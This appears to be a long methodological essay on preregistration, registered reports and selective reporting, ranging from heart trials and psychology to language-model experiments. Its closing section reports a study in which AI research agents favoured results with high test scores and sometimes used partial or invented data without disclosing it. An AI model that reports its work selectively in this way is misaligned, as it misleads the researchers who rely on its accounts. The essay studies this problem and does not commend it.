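A study's results can also influence whether reviewers think it is good enough to publish, even if hindsight plays no part. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication prejudices*, asked 75 journal reviewers to referee manuscripts that described identical experimental procedures but reported positive, negative, mixed or no results. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their theoretical views. They also agreed poorly with one another. Mahoney remarked that someone who read only their comments would hardly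 guess that the manuscripts were nearly the same.

Mahoney called this confirmatory bias. The positive results in his manuscripts seem to have been the ones that the reviewers' theory favoured, so it is hard to tell whether reviewers preferred positive results or agreement with their theory. A forecast might persuade reviewers who simply prefer positive results that a null result was informative, but reviewers who prefer agreement with their theory already have an expectation, which the authors' forecast may not replace. The forecast could even give a reviewer who dislikes the result another reason to reject it, because the authors had expected something else.

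Other researchers have since run similar experiments in other fields. Emerson and colleagues ran one with medical scientists in 2010. In psychology, *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results*, a Discover column by the pseudonymous writer Neuroskeptic, describes an experiment on a conference's reviewers. Those reviewers favoured positive results, but the effect was not huge, so the strong bias in Mahoney's 75 reviewers may not hold everywhere.

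### Can outside forecasts protect a null result?

In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed that researchers collect expert forecasts before anyone knows the results. One hope was that this would help null results in review. A reviewer may object to a null result by saying that everybody knew the treatment wouldn't work. If experts had forecast a large effect, that objection would be false and the null result would be new information. This benefit depends on reviewers valuing a null result more when it contradicts what experts expected.

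Chopra and colleagues tested whether researchers think the publication system works like this. In April and May 2022 they invited 14,087 economists at 200 leading institutions to take a short online survey, and 480 completed it. Each respondent judged four vignettes (brief descriptions of hypothetical studies) adapted from real papers.

One vignette described a trial testing whether financial aid would help more students complete a bachelor's degree. Half of the 1,188 high-school graduates in the trial, most of them from poor families, received $8,000 in aid for a year. Each participant read one of two versions of the vignette, assigned at random. In one, aid raised the completion rate by 6.6 percentage points, from a base of 17%. In the other, it raised the rate by 1.1 points. The two estimates were equally precise, with a standard error of 2.9 points, but only the first was statistically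 significant.

The forecast in each vignette was also randomly assigned. A third of the vignettes contained no forecast, in another third a group of experts had predicted a large effect, and in the rest they had predicted almost none. For the aid trial, the average prediction of 24 experts was either 5.7 points or 0.2 points. The participant then estimated the chance that a named journal would eventually publish the study.

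On average, the economists estimated that a study with a null result had a roughly 43% chance of publication, compared with 57% for the same study with a significant result, a difference of 14.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.2). They also rated the null study 0.37 standard deviations lower in quality and 0.33 lower in importance. Journal editors and highly cited researchers penalized null results about as much as PhD students did.

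If the economists had thought that journals favor surprising results, a forecast of a large effect should have reduced the penalty. Suppose a reader of the aid trial takes the experts' average forecast as her own expectation and the standard deviation of their forecasts, 3.2 points, as her uncertainty. If the experts had predicted 5.7 points, a null result of 1.1 would lower her estimate to about 3.2. If they had predicted 0.2, the same result would raise it only to about 0.7. The unexpected null result would change her estimate five times as much, so by Frankel and Kasy's reasoning there is a stronger case for publishing it.

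The economists' answers showed the opposite pattern. When experts had forecast a large effect, the penalty was 6.3 points larger than with no forecast (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 11.4). When experts had forecast a null, the penalty did not change detectably (interval from 6.7 points larger to 3 points smaller). Even a 3-point reduction would offset only a small part of the 14.1-point penalty.

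Chopra and colleagues caution that they measured the effects of the forecasts less precisely than the main penalty. The difference between the two forecast conditions is uncertain (p = 0.073), so the survey gives only moderate support to the claim that economists expect journals to treat surprising null results worse than unsurprising ones. The forecast did not narrow the penalty, which is the gap between the null and significant versions of a study. That gap can widen because the null version looks less publishable or because the significant version, now backed by experts, looks more publishable.

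This finding seriously weakens the hope that forecasts will protect null results. For forecasts to do so, evaluators must value a null result more when experts had predicted a large effect, but these economists expected journals to value it less. Forecasts also did not help when experts had correctly predicted no effect. If AI reviewers behave as these economists expected journals to, a team whose experiment finds no harmful behaviour could publish careful outside forecasts alongside its result and gain nothing, or even make its paper harder to publish.

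Still, the participants were predicting what a journal would do, not refereeing a paper. A forecast of a large effect did not significantly change their own ratings of a null study's quality, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable change in either direction. They may have respected the surprising null results themselves but expected others not to. They were also economists who read a few lines about each study, and only 3.4% of those invited took part. A reviewer of an AI paper would have the full methods, might know the subject well, and might have to decide whether a finding called for safety measures. The forecasts came from outside experts, so the survey did not test how reviewers treat authors' predictions about their own work.

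When a finding is hazardous, the troubling surprise is usually that an AI system does something harmful that experts thought it would not do, which is the opposite of a null result. The closest match in the survey is a significant result after experts had forecast almost no effect. In that condition, the gap between significant and null results should have widened if the economists expected journals to give such a discovery extra credit, or narrowed if they expected journals to distrust it. Neither change was detectable. This is weak evidence because none of the vignettes involved danger, but it does not support the idea that a forecast will make reviewers take an unexpected hazardous finding more seriously.

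In a further experiment, Chopra and colleagues showed the vignettes to 95 graduate students and early-career economists and asked how precisely each study had estimated its main result. The participants rated null results as 1.27 standard deviations less precise, even though the standard errors were identical. Forecasts do not address this mistake, but reporting standard errors instead of p-values might reduce it. In the main survey, the penalty was 3.7 points larger when participants saw p-values, though the confidence interval for that difference includes zero.

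Chopra and colleagues emphasise pre-results review, the procedure behind registered reports, as the remedy. Referees make their decision before they see the result. If they are given a forecast instead, they still see the result and may not weigh it against what experts believed.

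## What registration has changed in medicine, psychology and economics

Chopra and colleagues' remedy, having referees decide whether to accept a paper before they see the result, has already been tried. The psychology journal *Cortex* began accepting registered reports in 2013, and ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of medical trials, opened in 2000. Researchers have since compared studies that used such schemes with studies that did not, usually by counting how many confirmed their main hypothesis. A lower count among registered studies could mean that registration reduces selective reporting, but it could also mean that researchers tend to register hypotheses that are less likely to be confirmed.

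### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. Kaplan and Irvin recalculated each trial's main result and called it null if the 95% confidence interval included no effect. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

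The registry made investigators name their primary outcome, the main measure by which a trial is judged. Kaplan and Irvin checked what the later trials could have claimed without that rule, and found that 12 of the 25 had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If investigators had been free to choose the outcome, about half of these trials might have reported success, close to the earlier rate of 57%. This seems the most persuasive part of the study. It doesn't prove that the earlier investigators picked their outcomes after the fact, but 7 of their 30 papers named no primary outcome, which would have made doing so easy.

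Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim. Tougher comparisons don't explain the change, since trials used placebos about as often before 2000 (60%) as after (64%). Unpublished failures can't explain much either, because nearly all trials of this size are published. But better ordinary heart care may have contributed by leaving less for a new drug to add. So may the institute's direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

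Another difficulty is that many of the later trials must have been registered after they were under way. By the start years that Kaplan and Irvin list, 18 of the 25 received their first funding before 2000, when there was no public registry to enter. The two trials from the Women's Health Study date from 1991. Such late entries were not preregistrations in the strict sense. They could still bind investigators who had not yet seen the outcomes, but the fall from 57% to 8% is not clean evidence about plans written before data collection.

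*Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) cites two other medical comparisons with different results. One found no difference between the outcomes of registered and unregistered trials. The other, of trials included in Cochrane's systematic reviews, found larger effects in the unregistered ones.

### Registered reports in psychology

The widest gap between registered and ordinary studies is in psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

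Many early registered reports were replications, which people often run because they doubt the original result. Testing less likely hypotheses must therefore explain some of the difference in success rates, but it cannot easily explain all of it. With the customary 80% power, only 80% of papers would report success even if every hypothesis were true. On that assumption, at least 16 points of the 96% must come from selective reporting, specification search or something similar. The remaining 36 points, from 80% down to 44%, could reflect the choice of hypotheses. Psychology experiments often have less than 80% power, which would raise the 16-point minimum.

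Comparisons that include ordinary preregistrations find smaller gaps. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker and colleagues (2023) summarise two comparisons that mixed preregistrations with registered reports. Schäfer and Schwarz found 64% positive results in the registered group and 79% in the unregistered one, while Toth and colleagues found 48% and 66%. Van den Akker and colleagues' own comparison included only studies preregistered without peer review, and it found no gap. Wiseman and Watt report that about 68% of results were positive in both groups.

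Schäfer and Schwarz found similar average effect sizes in registered reports (0.18) and plain preregistrations (0.22), and the typical effect in their registered group as a whole was less than half that in the unregistered group. This fits poorly with the view that registration's effect comes entirely from the referees and not from the time stamp. Wiseman and Watt lean toward that view, adding that a researcher can more easily bury a registry entry than withdraw a registered report.

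### A field that may have nothing to find

Parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities such as seeing the future, offers a way around the problem of risky hypotheses. If nobody has such abilities, every hypothesis that predicts them is false, registered or not, and sound tests at the 5% threshold should succeed about 5% of the time.

The *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran an early form of registered reports from 1976 to 1992. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) found that researchers who used the scheme confirmed 11 of 131 hypotheses, or 8.4% (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 16.8), compared with 66 of 232, or 28.4%, in ordinary papers. Only the rate in the registered reports is compatible with chance, as one would expect if the scheme removed most of the selective reporting.

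Wiseman and Watt then examined a registry at the University of Edinburgh that opened in 2012. Its administrators review the plans of confirmatory studies, ask for revisions to almost every one, and don't let researchers withdraw a plan once testing has begun. The registered experiments supported 16 of 100 hypotheses, and unregistered experiments in the same journals supported 95 of 204 (46.6%). Even the registered rate is clearly above 5%. Wiseman and Watt point out that registration doesn't prevent bad randomisation or stop participants from picking up information through their ordinary senses. Eight of the 53 registered confirmatory studies had not yet returned results, and researchers had discontinued five.

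Assuming psychic powers do not exist, these comparisons are the best available evidence that the gap does not come only from researchers registering hypotheses that were unlikely to be true. However, the comparisons are not experiments, and the registered studies may have been better designed in other ways.

### Registration with and without an analysis plan

Economists can register a trial without writing down how they will analyse it. The American Economic Association's registry requires only an outline. A pre-analysis plan, which states in detail the hypotheses and how the researchers will test them, is optional. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, used this difference to study registration and pre-analysis plans separately. They gathered 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles reporting randomised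 trials in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, and 44 of those had a plan.

Brodeur and colleagues mainly used a caliper test, which compares the number of results just above a significance threshold with the number just below it. Unbiased results would not bunch just above the usual threshold of 1.96, so a surplus there suggests that researchers searched for significance or that journals selected for it, though the test cannot distinguish between the two. In the preregistered trials, the share of near-threshold results that were significant was 2 percentage points lower than in the others, a difference well within chance. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that significant results were 1.65 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones among preregistered trials, and 1.67 times as likely among the rest.

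The results changed when Brodeur and colleagues split the preregistered trials into those with a plan and those without. Trials with a plan had a share of just-significant results about 10 percentage points lower, and the estimated advantage of a significant result was 1.38 times with a plan and 2.09 times without. They had not planned this comparison and call it exploratory. The difference did not appear at the 10% threshold. The caliper test also did not clearly separate trials with a plan from trials that were not preregistered, so part of the contrast arises because preregistered trials without plans did badly. Perhaps some researchers leave out the plan because they want the credit for registering but not the constraint, in which case requiring them to attach one might change little. Brodeur and colleagues give a similar warning about mandates.

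A registration mandate can achieve little when its wording is loose. Since January 2018, the association's journals have required every submitted field experiment to have a registration number. Yet only 35% of the test statistics in those journals came from trials registered before they ended, which is a generous definition of preregistration. Only 29 of the 314 articles reported a trial registered before it started.

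Brodeur and colleagues posted a plan for their own study after collecting the test statistics. Because they can't prove that they posted it before running any analysis, they tell readers to treat the whole study as exploratory.

### When the paper departs from the plan

A registration restrains researchers only if someone compares it with the paper. Medicine has the longest experience of outcome switching, which means publishing different outcomes from the registered ones without saying so. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford checked 67 trials published in five leading medical journals in late 2015 against their registry entries or protocols. Nine had reported their outcomes properly, and the trials had added an average of about five undeclared outcomes each. The team wrote to the journals about the 58 that had not reported properly, and the journals published 23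 of the letters. Not every such discrepancy affects a trial's main claim, but Wiseman and Watt estimate that the published primary outcome differs from the registered one in around a third of registered trials.

Psychologists also often depart from their registered plans without disclosing it. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined the first 27 studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. According to Bastian's account on PLOS Blogs, only three had followed their plan fully or disclosed every departure. Some departures were trivial or debatable, but 14 studies reported unregistered analyses, and only three of these disclosed it. Five studies left out registered analyses, two of which disclosed the omission. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles and found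 that 52% of the studies omitted at least one registered hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% reversed a hypothesis's direction.

A reversed direction is the most worrying of these for anyone who wants to use predictions as a baseline. If the invented team had registered a prediction that misleading answers would increase, observed a decrease and written the paper as though it had expected a decrease, a reviewer who did not check the registry would draw the wrong conclusion from the result.

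Vague registrations make it harder to detect departures from them. Brodeur and colleagues found that about a third of the estimates in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration had not mentioned. Articles with vague registrations appeared to comply better, with 74% of their estimates matching a registered outcome, compared with 68% in articles with specific registrations. This is presumably because almost any measure counts as "health outcomes", while "incidence of cardiac arrest" is specific enough to check.

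An embarrassing failure of registration involved a paper about rigorous research. In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues, including Brian Nosek, reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects in social and behavioural science using large samples, preregistration and open methods. Attempts to replicate the effects succeeded 86% of the time, and the paper presented this as evidence that rigorous practices work. Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, went through the project's records and found that the laboratories had registered their individual studies, but nobody had registered the overall analysis behind the main claim, although the paper said it was registered. The project's early documents were largely about a different question, the "decline effect", in which findings shrink as researchers repeat them.

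The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its notice listed misstatements about what the project had set out to test, the missing preregistration, and measures and analyses chosen with knowledge of the data. The authors accepted that they had described the preregistration wrongly but disputed the other criticisms. The critics could make their case only because the records were public, so the episode is little evidence against registration itself. But it suggests that readers should not assume "preregistered" covers every claim in a paper, even when the authors include preregistration's best-known advocates.

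### Who chooses to register

All of these comparisons except the heart trials, where the whole field moved to registration at once, are weakened because researchers chose whether to register. Careful researchers may be more likely to register, and would have reported fewer flukes anyway. On PLOS Blogs, Bastian quotes van den Akker and colleagues' conclusion that causal claims about preregistration's effects "are difficult to make".

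Incentives could also affect which studies become registered reports. Bastian describes Anne Scheel's argument that the format benefits researchers whose results turn out dull, because they get a publication regardless. Researchers with spectacular results might have done better by holding out for a famous journal. If researchers can guess which kind of result they will get, the dull studies will end up as registered reports and the exciting ones elsewhere. Registered reports will then show fewer positive findings even if the format prevented no false ones.

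*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study that tried to control for differences between authors. In it, 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports against 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, and half of the pairs shared a lead author or a journal. The registered reports scored much higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis and about the same for novelty. The ordinary papers did not score higher on any of the 19 criteria. This makes it less likely that registered reports look better only because better researchers write them, though the same researcher may still choose different kinds of questions for each format.

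Random assignment would deal with both worries by spreading the careful researchers and the long shots evenly between projects that use registered reports and projects that don't. Nosek et al. (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, asked the US National Science Foundation to fund a randomised trial of registered reports. The trial would need to count abandoned projects as well as published papers because, as Simine Vazire warned at the Royal Society workshop, researchers may never run a study whose plan is rejected.

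The trial seems to have no published results yet. In their May 2026 review of the comparisons, Wiseman and Watt cite no results from it and treat the lack of random allocation as a limitation of all research of this type.

### What carries over to AI

A heart trial takes years and thousands of patients, and its funder knows that it exists. Nobody can quietly run it, dislike the result and run it again, so readers learn something even from a late registry entry. The invented team, however, could put all 400 medical questions to its three models in minutes, and could do so a dozen times before registering. Researchers have begun to test that objection to registration directly on language models. A time stamp alone is therefore not enough reason to expect the medical results to hold for such quick experiments. Those results apply better to large training runs, which cost too much to repeat casually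 and leave records with the people who pay for the computing.

A few months of peer review add little to a ten-year trial, but they would make a one-week AI experiment take many times longer. If review is what makes registered reports work, as the psychology comparisons weakly suggest, then the most important part of the process would also cause AI researchers the longest delay.

Detailed plans should carry over to AI more easily. An AI team can register the actual prompts, grading script and model versions, which leave much less to interpretation than a phrase like "health outcomes". In *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) say preregistration is probably valuable for benchmarks of systems and algorithms. As a small demonstration, they registered the exact prompts they would use to have ChatGPT-4o summarise a panel discussion,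 then disclosed that they had added an instruction to put the speaker's name at the start of each paragraph. Readers can see exactly how the prompts differed from the plan, but not how many times the team ran them. If the model is still available, readers can also run the registered prompts themselves, which they could not do with a heart trial.

A strict plan could also make a team miss what the plan doesn't cover. One pitfall that Bastian lists on PLOS Blogs is "model myopia", where researchers report a single planned analysis and ignore other reasonable ones. In a heart trial, the usual fear is that a useless drug will look effective, but in a test for dangerous behaviour, missing the behaviour may be worse than a false alarm. A team that registers one prompt should therefore also try others and label what it finds with them as exploratory.

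The comparisons provide the least evidence about stated predictions. They concern plans, outcomes and refereeing, and none isolates the effect of authors writing down the size of the result they expect. The nearest case is the 39 economics articles with a registration but no analysis plan, where researchers had made a public commitment but left their methods mostly open. Those articles showed no sign of less selective reporting. An AI team that published only its forecast of 8 points, without the questions and the grading rule, would be in much the same position.

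## Tests of selective reporting in language model studies

The hypothesis in the invented study, that a model trained to hide fees will also mislead people about medicine, leaves most of the experiment undecided. The team has to choose a model and version and write the prompt, perhaps with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the question). It has to set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and top-p, which restricts the model to its more probable words. It also has to limit the length of answers and decide how to retry failed requests and count refusals. Few people want to grade thousands of medical answers by hand, so the team will probably use a second language model as the judge. It then has to write a prompt for the judge and a parsing rule that turns the judge's replies into "misleading" or "not misleading".

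Five wordings, three temperatures, two judges, two ways of counting refusals and two parsing rules already give 120 versions of the experiment, and a reviewer would probably accept any one of them. Vaccaro lists 28 such choices in her position paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. She argues that the danger comes from having this much freedom when each attempt costs little. Psychologists also have many choices, but they need more volunteers for each new attempt. Standard benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed.

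### One experiment in 2,430 versions

To see how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a simple experiment. It tested for anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate. People first asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres usually give a higher estimate of its length than people first asked about 500 kilometres. Vaccaro combined nine models from three families with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers. For each combination she calculated an anchoring index, which is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if estimates move as far as the anchor does. In people the index is typically between 0.3 and 0.6.

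Her results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring, and defended the method each time. Even a report of the effect in three models would be weak evidence, because the researcher could choose three models out of nine in 84 ways and might have chosen the three that agreed.

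The simulation shows that researchers could have reached contradictory conclusions, but not how often they would, and Vaccaro calls it illustrative. The highest and lowest of 2,430 noisy estimates will be far apart even if the true effect never changes. Some of the variation may also be real, because models may anchor on one question and not on another. A study whose registered plan covered only one of those questions would not detect the difference.

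### What the template asks for

Researchers who use Vaccaro's template settle these choices before they collect data, starting with the model. They give the exact version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview, because "GPT-4" is too vague. They add the date of access, because providers can change how a model behaves without changing its name. For a model with public weights, they give a code that identifies the exact file and say whether they compressed the model. They also register the decoding settings, the random seeds, and the limits on length, time and retries.

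Researchers register prompts word for word, including system prompts and any worked examples, because small changes in wording or formatting can alter a model's answers. If the model looks up documents, they also register the document collection and the search method.

The next field is the pilot history, which covers how many prompts the team tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. A team that tried fifteen prompts before registering one may have picked it because it produced the expected effect. A reader who knows about the other fourteen can expect a smaller effect when the prompt is tested again.

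Researchers name their main outcome and statistical test, state how they will interpret its result, and mark which analyses are exploratory. If a language model does the grading, they register its version and prompt, and say what they will do if it refuses or if judges disagree.

Exclusion rules can decide a study's result. Suppose that in the invented study, each honest model gave 20 misleading answers to the 400 questions and refused none, while each fee-hiding model gave 30 misleading answers and refused 100 questions. With refusals included in the total, the rates are 5% and 7.5%, a rise of 2.5 points. If the team leaves out refusals, the same answers give the fee-hiding models a rate of 30 out of 300, or 10%, and the rise doubles to 5 points. This moves the result from a band that the team thought 20% likely to one that it thought 65% likely.

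When checking robustness, researchers list every model and prompt they plan to try, and later report the results for all of them. Finding an effect in three out of three models is much better evidence than finding it in three out of six and reporting only those three.

The template also allows staged designs, in which a pilot determines the next step, as long as the team writes down the rule first. Vaccaro's example covers tasks too hard or too easy to reveal a difference. If accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, the researchers will lengthen the context by 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process). If accuracy is above 90%, they will switch to harder items from a backup set. With such a rule, a team can't decide that a task was too hard just because the effect failed to appear.

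Finally, researchers say whether they will share their code and raw outputs. For commercial models, Vaccaro encourages them to keep complete logs, because they may be unable to reproduce the models' answers later.

She describes no field for the size of the effect the researchers expect. The interpretation rule may include a minimum effect size, but that is the smallest effect that would count as support. The invented team would have to add its forecast of 8 points itself.

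### When an experiment costs a dollar

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) replaced human participants in economic experiments with language models. According to Vaccaro's quotation from the 2023 version, they found it hard to see how registration would help when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. On this view, registration works for experiments on people because those experiments are expensive to repeat.

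In their February 2026 revision, Horton and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can "prompt hack", their name for a specification search over prompts. They suggest reporting results under many variations of the prompt that the researcher only partly controls, and publishing all the code so that anyone can rerun the experiment for a few dollars. They tried such variations on an experiment in which a model judges whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. They repeated it in ten languages, in ten variants that GPT-4 wrote about other goods and events, and in ten more that they had told GPT-4 to design to get different answers.

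Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can easily search through many alternatives and leave no trace of them in the paper. Registration, she says, discourages such searches now that cost no longer does. She points out that researchers widely endorse registering meta-analyses, which combine the results of published studies, even though anyone can redo one at almost no cost. She also argues that public code reproduces only what the authors reported, not what they tried and abandoned. Reviewers could look for those abandoned alternatives themselves, but few have the time.

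Vaccaro is right about the danger, but registration does not restore the friction. A team that tries 20 independent configurations and then registers the best one has the same 64% chance of a false positive in its pilot as a team that registers nothing. If it reruns that configuration on the same questions with the same model, it will probably get the same result. Horton and colleagues' variations offer better protection because a fluke of one prompt is unlikely to recur across thirty others, but researchers could still choose which variations to report. To prevent this, Vaccaro proposes registering the whole set of variations and a rule for combining them, which works better than either registration or variations alone. For her anchoring study, for example, she could have committed in advance to reporting the median of all 2,430 results.

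The value of a registered plan also depends on the purpose of the experiment. Horton and colleagues mainly recommend simulations for exploring ideas before testing them on people, so a later human experiment can reveal a misleading result. A study of whether a model deceives its users has no such follow-up. If the model or its training data is dangerous, the team may not release it, and then outsiders can't rerun the study. A registered plan is most valuable in that case, because readers have few other ways to check the results.

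Researchers can still explore first and register afterwards. To expose this, Vaccaro relies on the pilot history and on having authors attest that they have not begun collecting data. The history should help with honest researchers, who might otherwise forget how much they had tried, but it is weak protection against dishonest ones because reviewers cannot see the accounts used for earlier runs.

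### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a protocol that does not rely on researchers being honest about earlier runs. Researchers develop their procedure on existing models, with as many attempts as they like. They then register the final version and a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the procedure on the first eligible model released after registration. They cannot have tuned the procedure to that model, because it was not available when they registered it.

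The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming families of models and setting thresholds for price, benchmark scores and invalid answers. Researchers should also say in advance what they will do if a new family appears.

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks in which they knew there was no effect to find. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The reviews are older than public chatbots, so presumably none were written by AI. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. There was no intervention between the two days, and the second day was lower in 49 of the 100 pairs, but an opportunistic researcher might want to claim that an intervention had reduced people's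 eating.

Thomas and colleagues counted a configuration as a successful hack if it made a model label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or pick the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. The term "hack" comes from "p-hacking", which means searching for a specification that gives a statistically significant result. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One was a plain prompt, and five changed the wording, for instance by hinting that polished prose may be a sign of AI or by describing the dietary intervention as promising. Two changed the decoding settings, and three gave the model ten items at a time.

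Their main measure is the mitigation rate, the share of hacks that fail on the next model. Let H(m, c) be 1 if configuration c hacks model m, and 0 if it does not. Let next(m, c) be the next released model that gives valid output under c. Then

mitigation rate = #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and H(next(m, c), c) = 0} / #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and next(m, c) exists}

For example, GPT 5.1 Chat labelled 8% of the reviews as AI-written when the prompt contained the hint about polished prose. The next model to give valid answers, Grok 4.1 Fast, labelled only 2%, so the protocol would have stopped this hack.

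In the review task, 17 of 23 hacks failed on the next model, a mitigation rate of 73.9% (95% confidence interval 53.5 to 87.5). In the diet task, 32 of 44 failed, or 72.7% (58.2 to 83.7).

Most of these results come from 14 models that were already available. On 25 March 2026, Thomas and colleagues registered their own study and waited for the next eligible model, Grok 4.20, which xAI released six days later. Seven configurations had hacked the model before it, GPT 5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. Nobody could have tuned against Grok 4.20, but the test was very small, and six failures out of seven are compatible with a true failure rate from about 49% to 97%. GPT 5.4 was missing from the registered list of pilot models because it had come out shortly before. If GPT 5.3 Chat takes its place, the published results give five failures out of five, so the omission did not make the protocol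 look better.

Thomas and colleagues also considered opportunistic researchers, who register either the configuration with the largest effect on the current model or the one that has hacked the most models so far. At least 60% of the hacks still failed. When they restricted the protocol to one provider's models at a time, at least 50% failed, though some of these groups were small. A researcher who used a newer model without registering anything could still have found a false result by searching the six models released after the registration, since at least one of the 11 configurations hacked four of them.

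### How much of the protection is chance?

The 53% threshold in the diet task is low for 100 items, because a fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. If the models had been guessing, around 69% of hacks would therefore have failed on the next model. Thomas and colleagues state that statistical significance would require 59% and that they set a lower threshold to detect small shifts. Only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%.

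In their published results for the diet task, 44 of the 184 valid combinations of model and configuration (24%) reached the threshold. Configurations that had hacked one model reached the threshold on the next model 27% of the time, so searching was barely better than picking a configuration at random. In the review task, 12% of all valid combinations were hacks, but configurations that had hacked one model also hacked the next 26% of the time, so searching roughly doubled the chance of a false result, even under the protocol.

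This still supports the protocol, since its purpose is to remove the advantage of searching. But the diet results give little reason to think a new model was necessary. If most of those hacks were noise, fresh diaries might have exposed them just as well on the old model, and Thomas and colleagues did not test this for false effects. The new model's advantage is that researchers cannot access it early, whereas a team that collects its own fresh diaries can look at them before it registers.

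Thomas and colleagues checked whether real effects survive the protocol, because a protocol that suppressed every finding would also suppress every hack. They resampled the diaries so that the second day was lower in 55% of the pairs, then 60%, and so on up to 95%. They then counted how often an effect detected on one model appeared again on the next. For comparison, they measured the same model a second time on resampled diaries. The two detection rates were similar and their confidence intervals overlapped at every effect strength, so any loss of power was too small for this test to detect.

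A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days (median 10.3) for an eligible model. Review of a registered report takes far longer.

Thomas and colleagues tested only yes-or-no tasks, with 100 items each, so the protocol may perform differently on long written answers or numerical scores. Researchers could also still release only some of their private entries, although AsPredicted blocks nearly identical entries and OSF makes private entries public after an embargo.

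### Studies of one particular model

Both tasks use the language model as a measuring instrument. The calories in a diary do not depend on which model estimates them, so a result that disappears with the next model was probably false. When the model itself is the subject of the study, the first result may instead have been true, and the new model may behave differently. The protocol cannot show which explanation is correct.

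This approach could suit the invented study, whose hypothesis concerns language models in general. The team would register its training data, questions and grading rule, then fine-tune the next eligible model that allows fine-tuning. If misleading answers also increased in that model, the finding would be more convincing than one from three models the team already knew well. If they did not, the team would learn that its claim was too broad, but not whether its earlier result was a fluke.

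The protocol does not suit a safety test of a single model that is about to be released. A developer that needs to know whether this model will help someone build a weapon would learn too little, and too late, from testing its successor. An outside evaluator could still use part of the protocol by registering its prompts and grading rule before the developer grants access to the model, which would prevent the evaluator from tuning them to that model.

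The developer's staff cannot give the same assurance, because they have used earlier versions of the model throughout its training. Readers should therefore be warier of the protocol when the authors work for the company that releases the next eligible model, or test that company's models before release.

### When AI agents do the searching

Automated research agents can write code, run experiments and draft papers. They can also think of the next prompt and run it, work that otherwise falls to a person even when an experiment costs only a dollar. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, counts an agent's unreported search over tests as p-hacking, whether or not the agent represents what it is doing as p-hacking. Typical systems keep no record of the comparisons they discard.

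Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for selective reporting. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes so that the systems could not have seen the answers in training. They then took five research attempts that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, and reversed the test scores so that the best attempt had the worst test score. Test data are for the final evaluation only, so a sound procedure for choosing which attempt to publish would have ignored the change. Both systems favoured attempts with high test scores, even when their training and validation results were poor.

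The bias Luo and colleagues found came from how the systems choose which experiments to report. They found no sign that either system deliberately reported only flattering metrics or looked at test data during training. Both sometimes used only part of the data, or made up new data, without disclosing this in the paper. Thomas and colleagues cite this work as evidence that AI scientist systems p-hack, which is a broader claim than the finding supports. Agents newer than these 2025 systems may behave differently.

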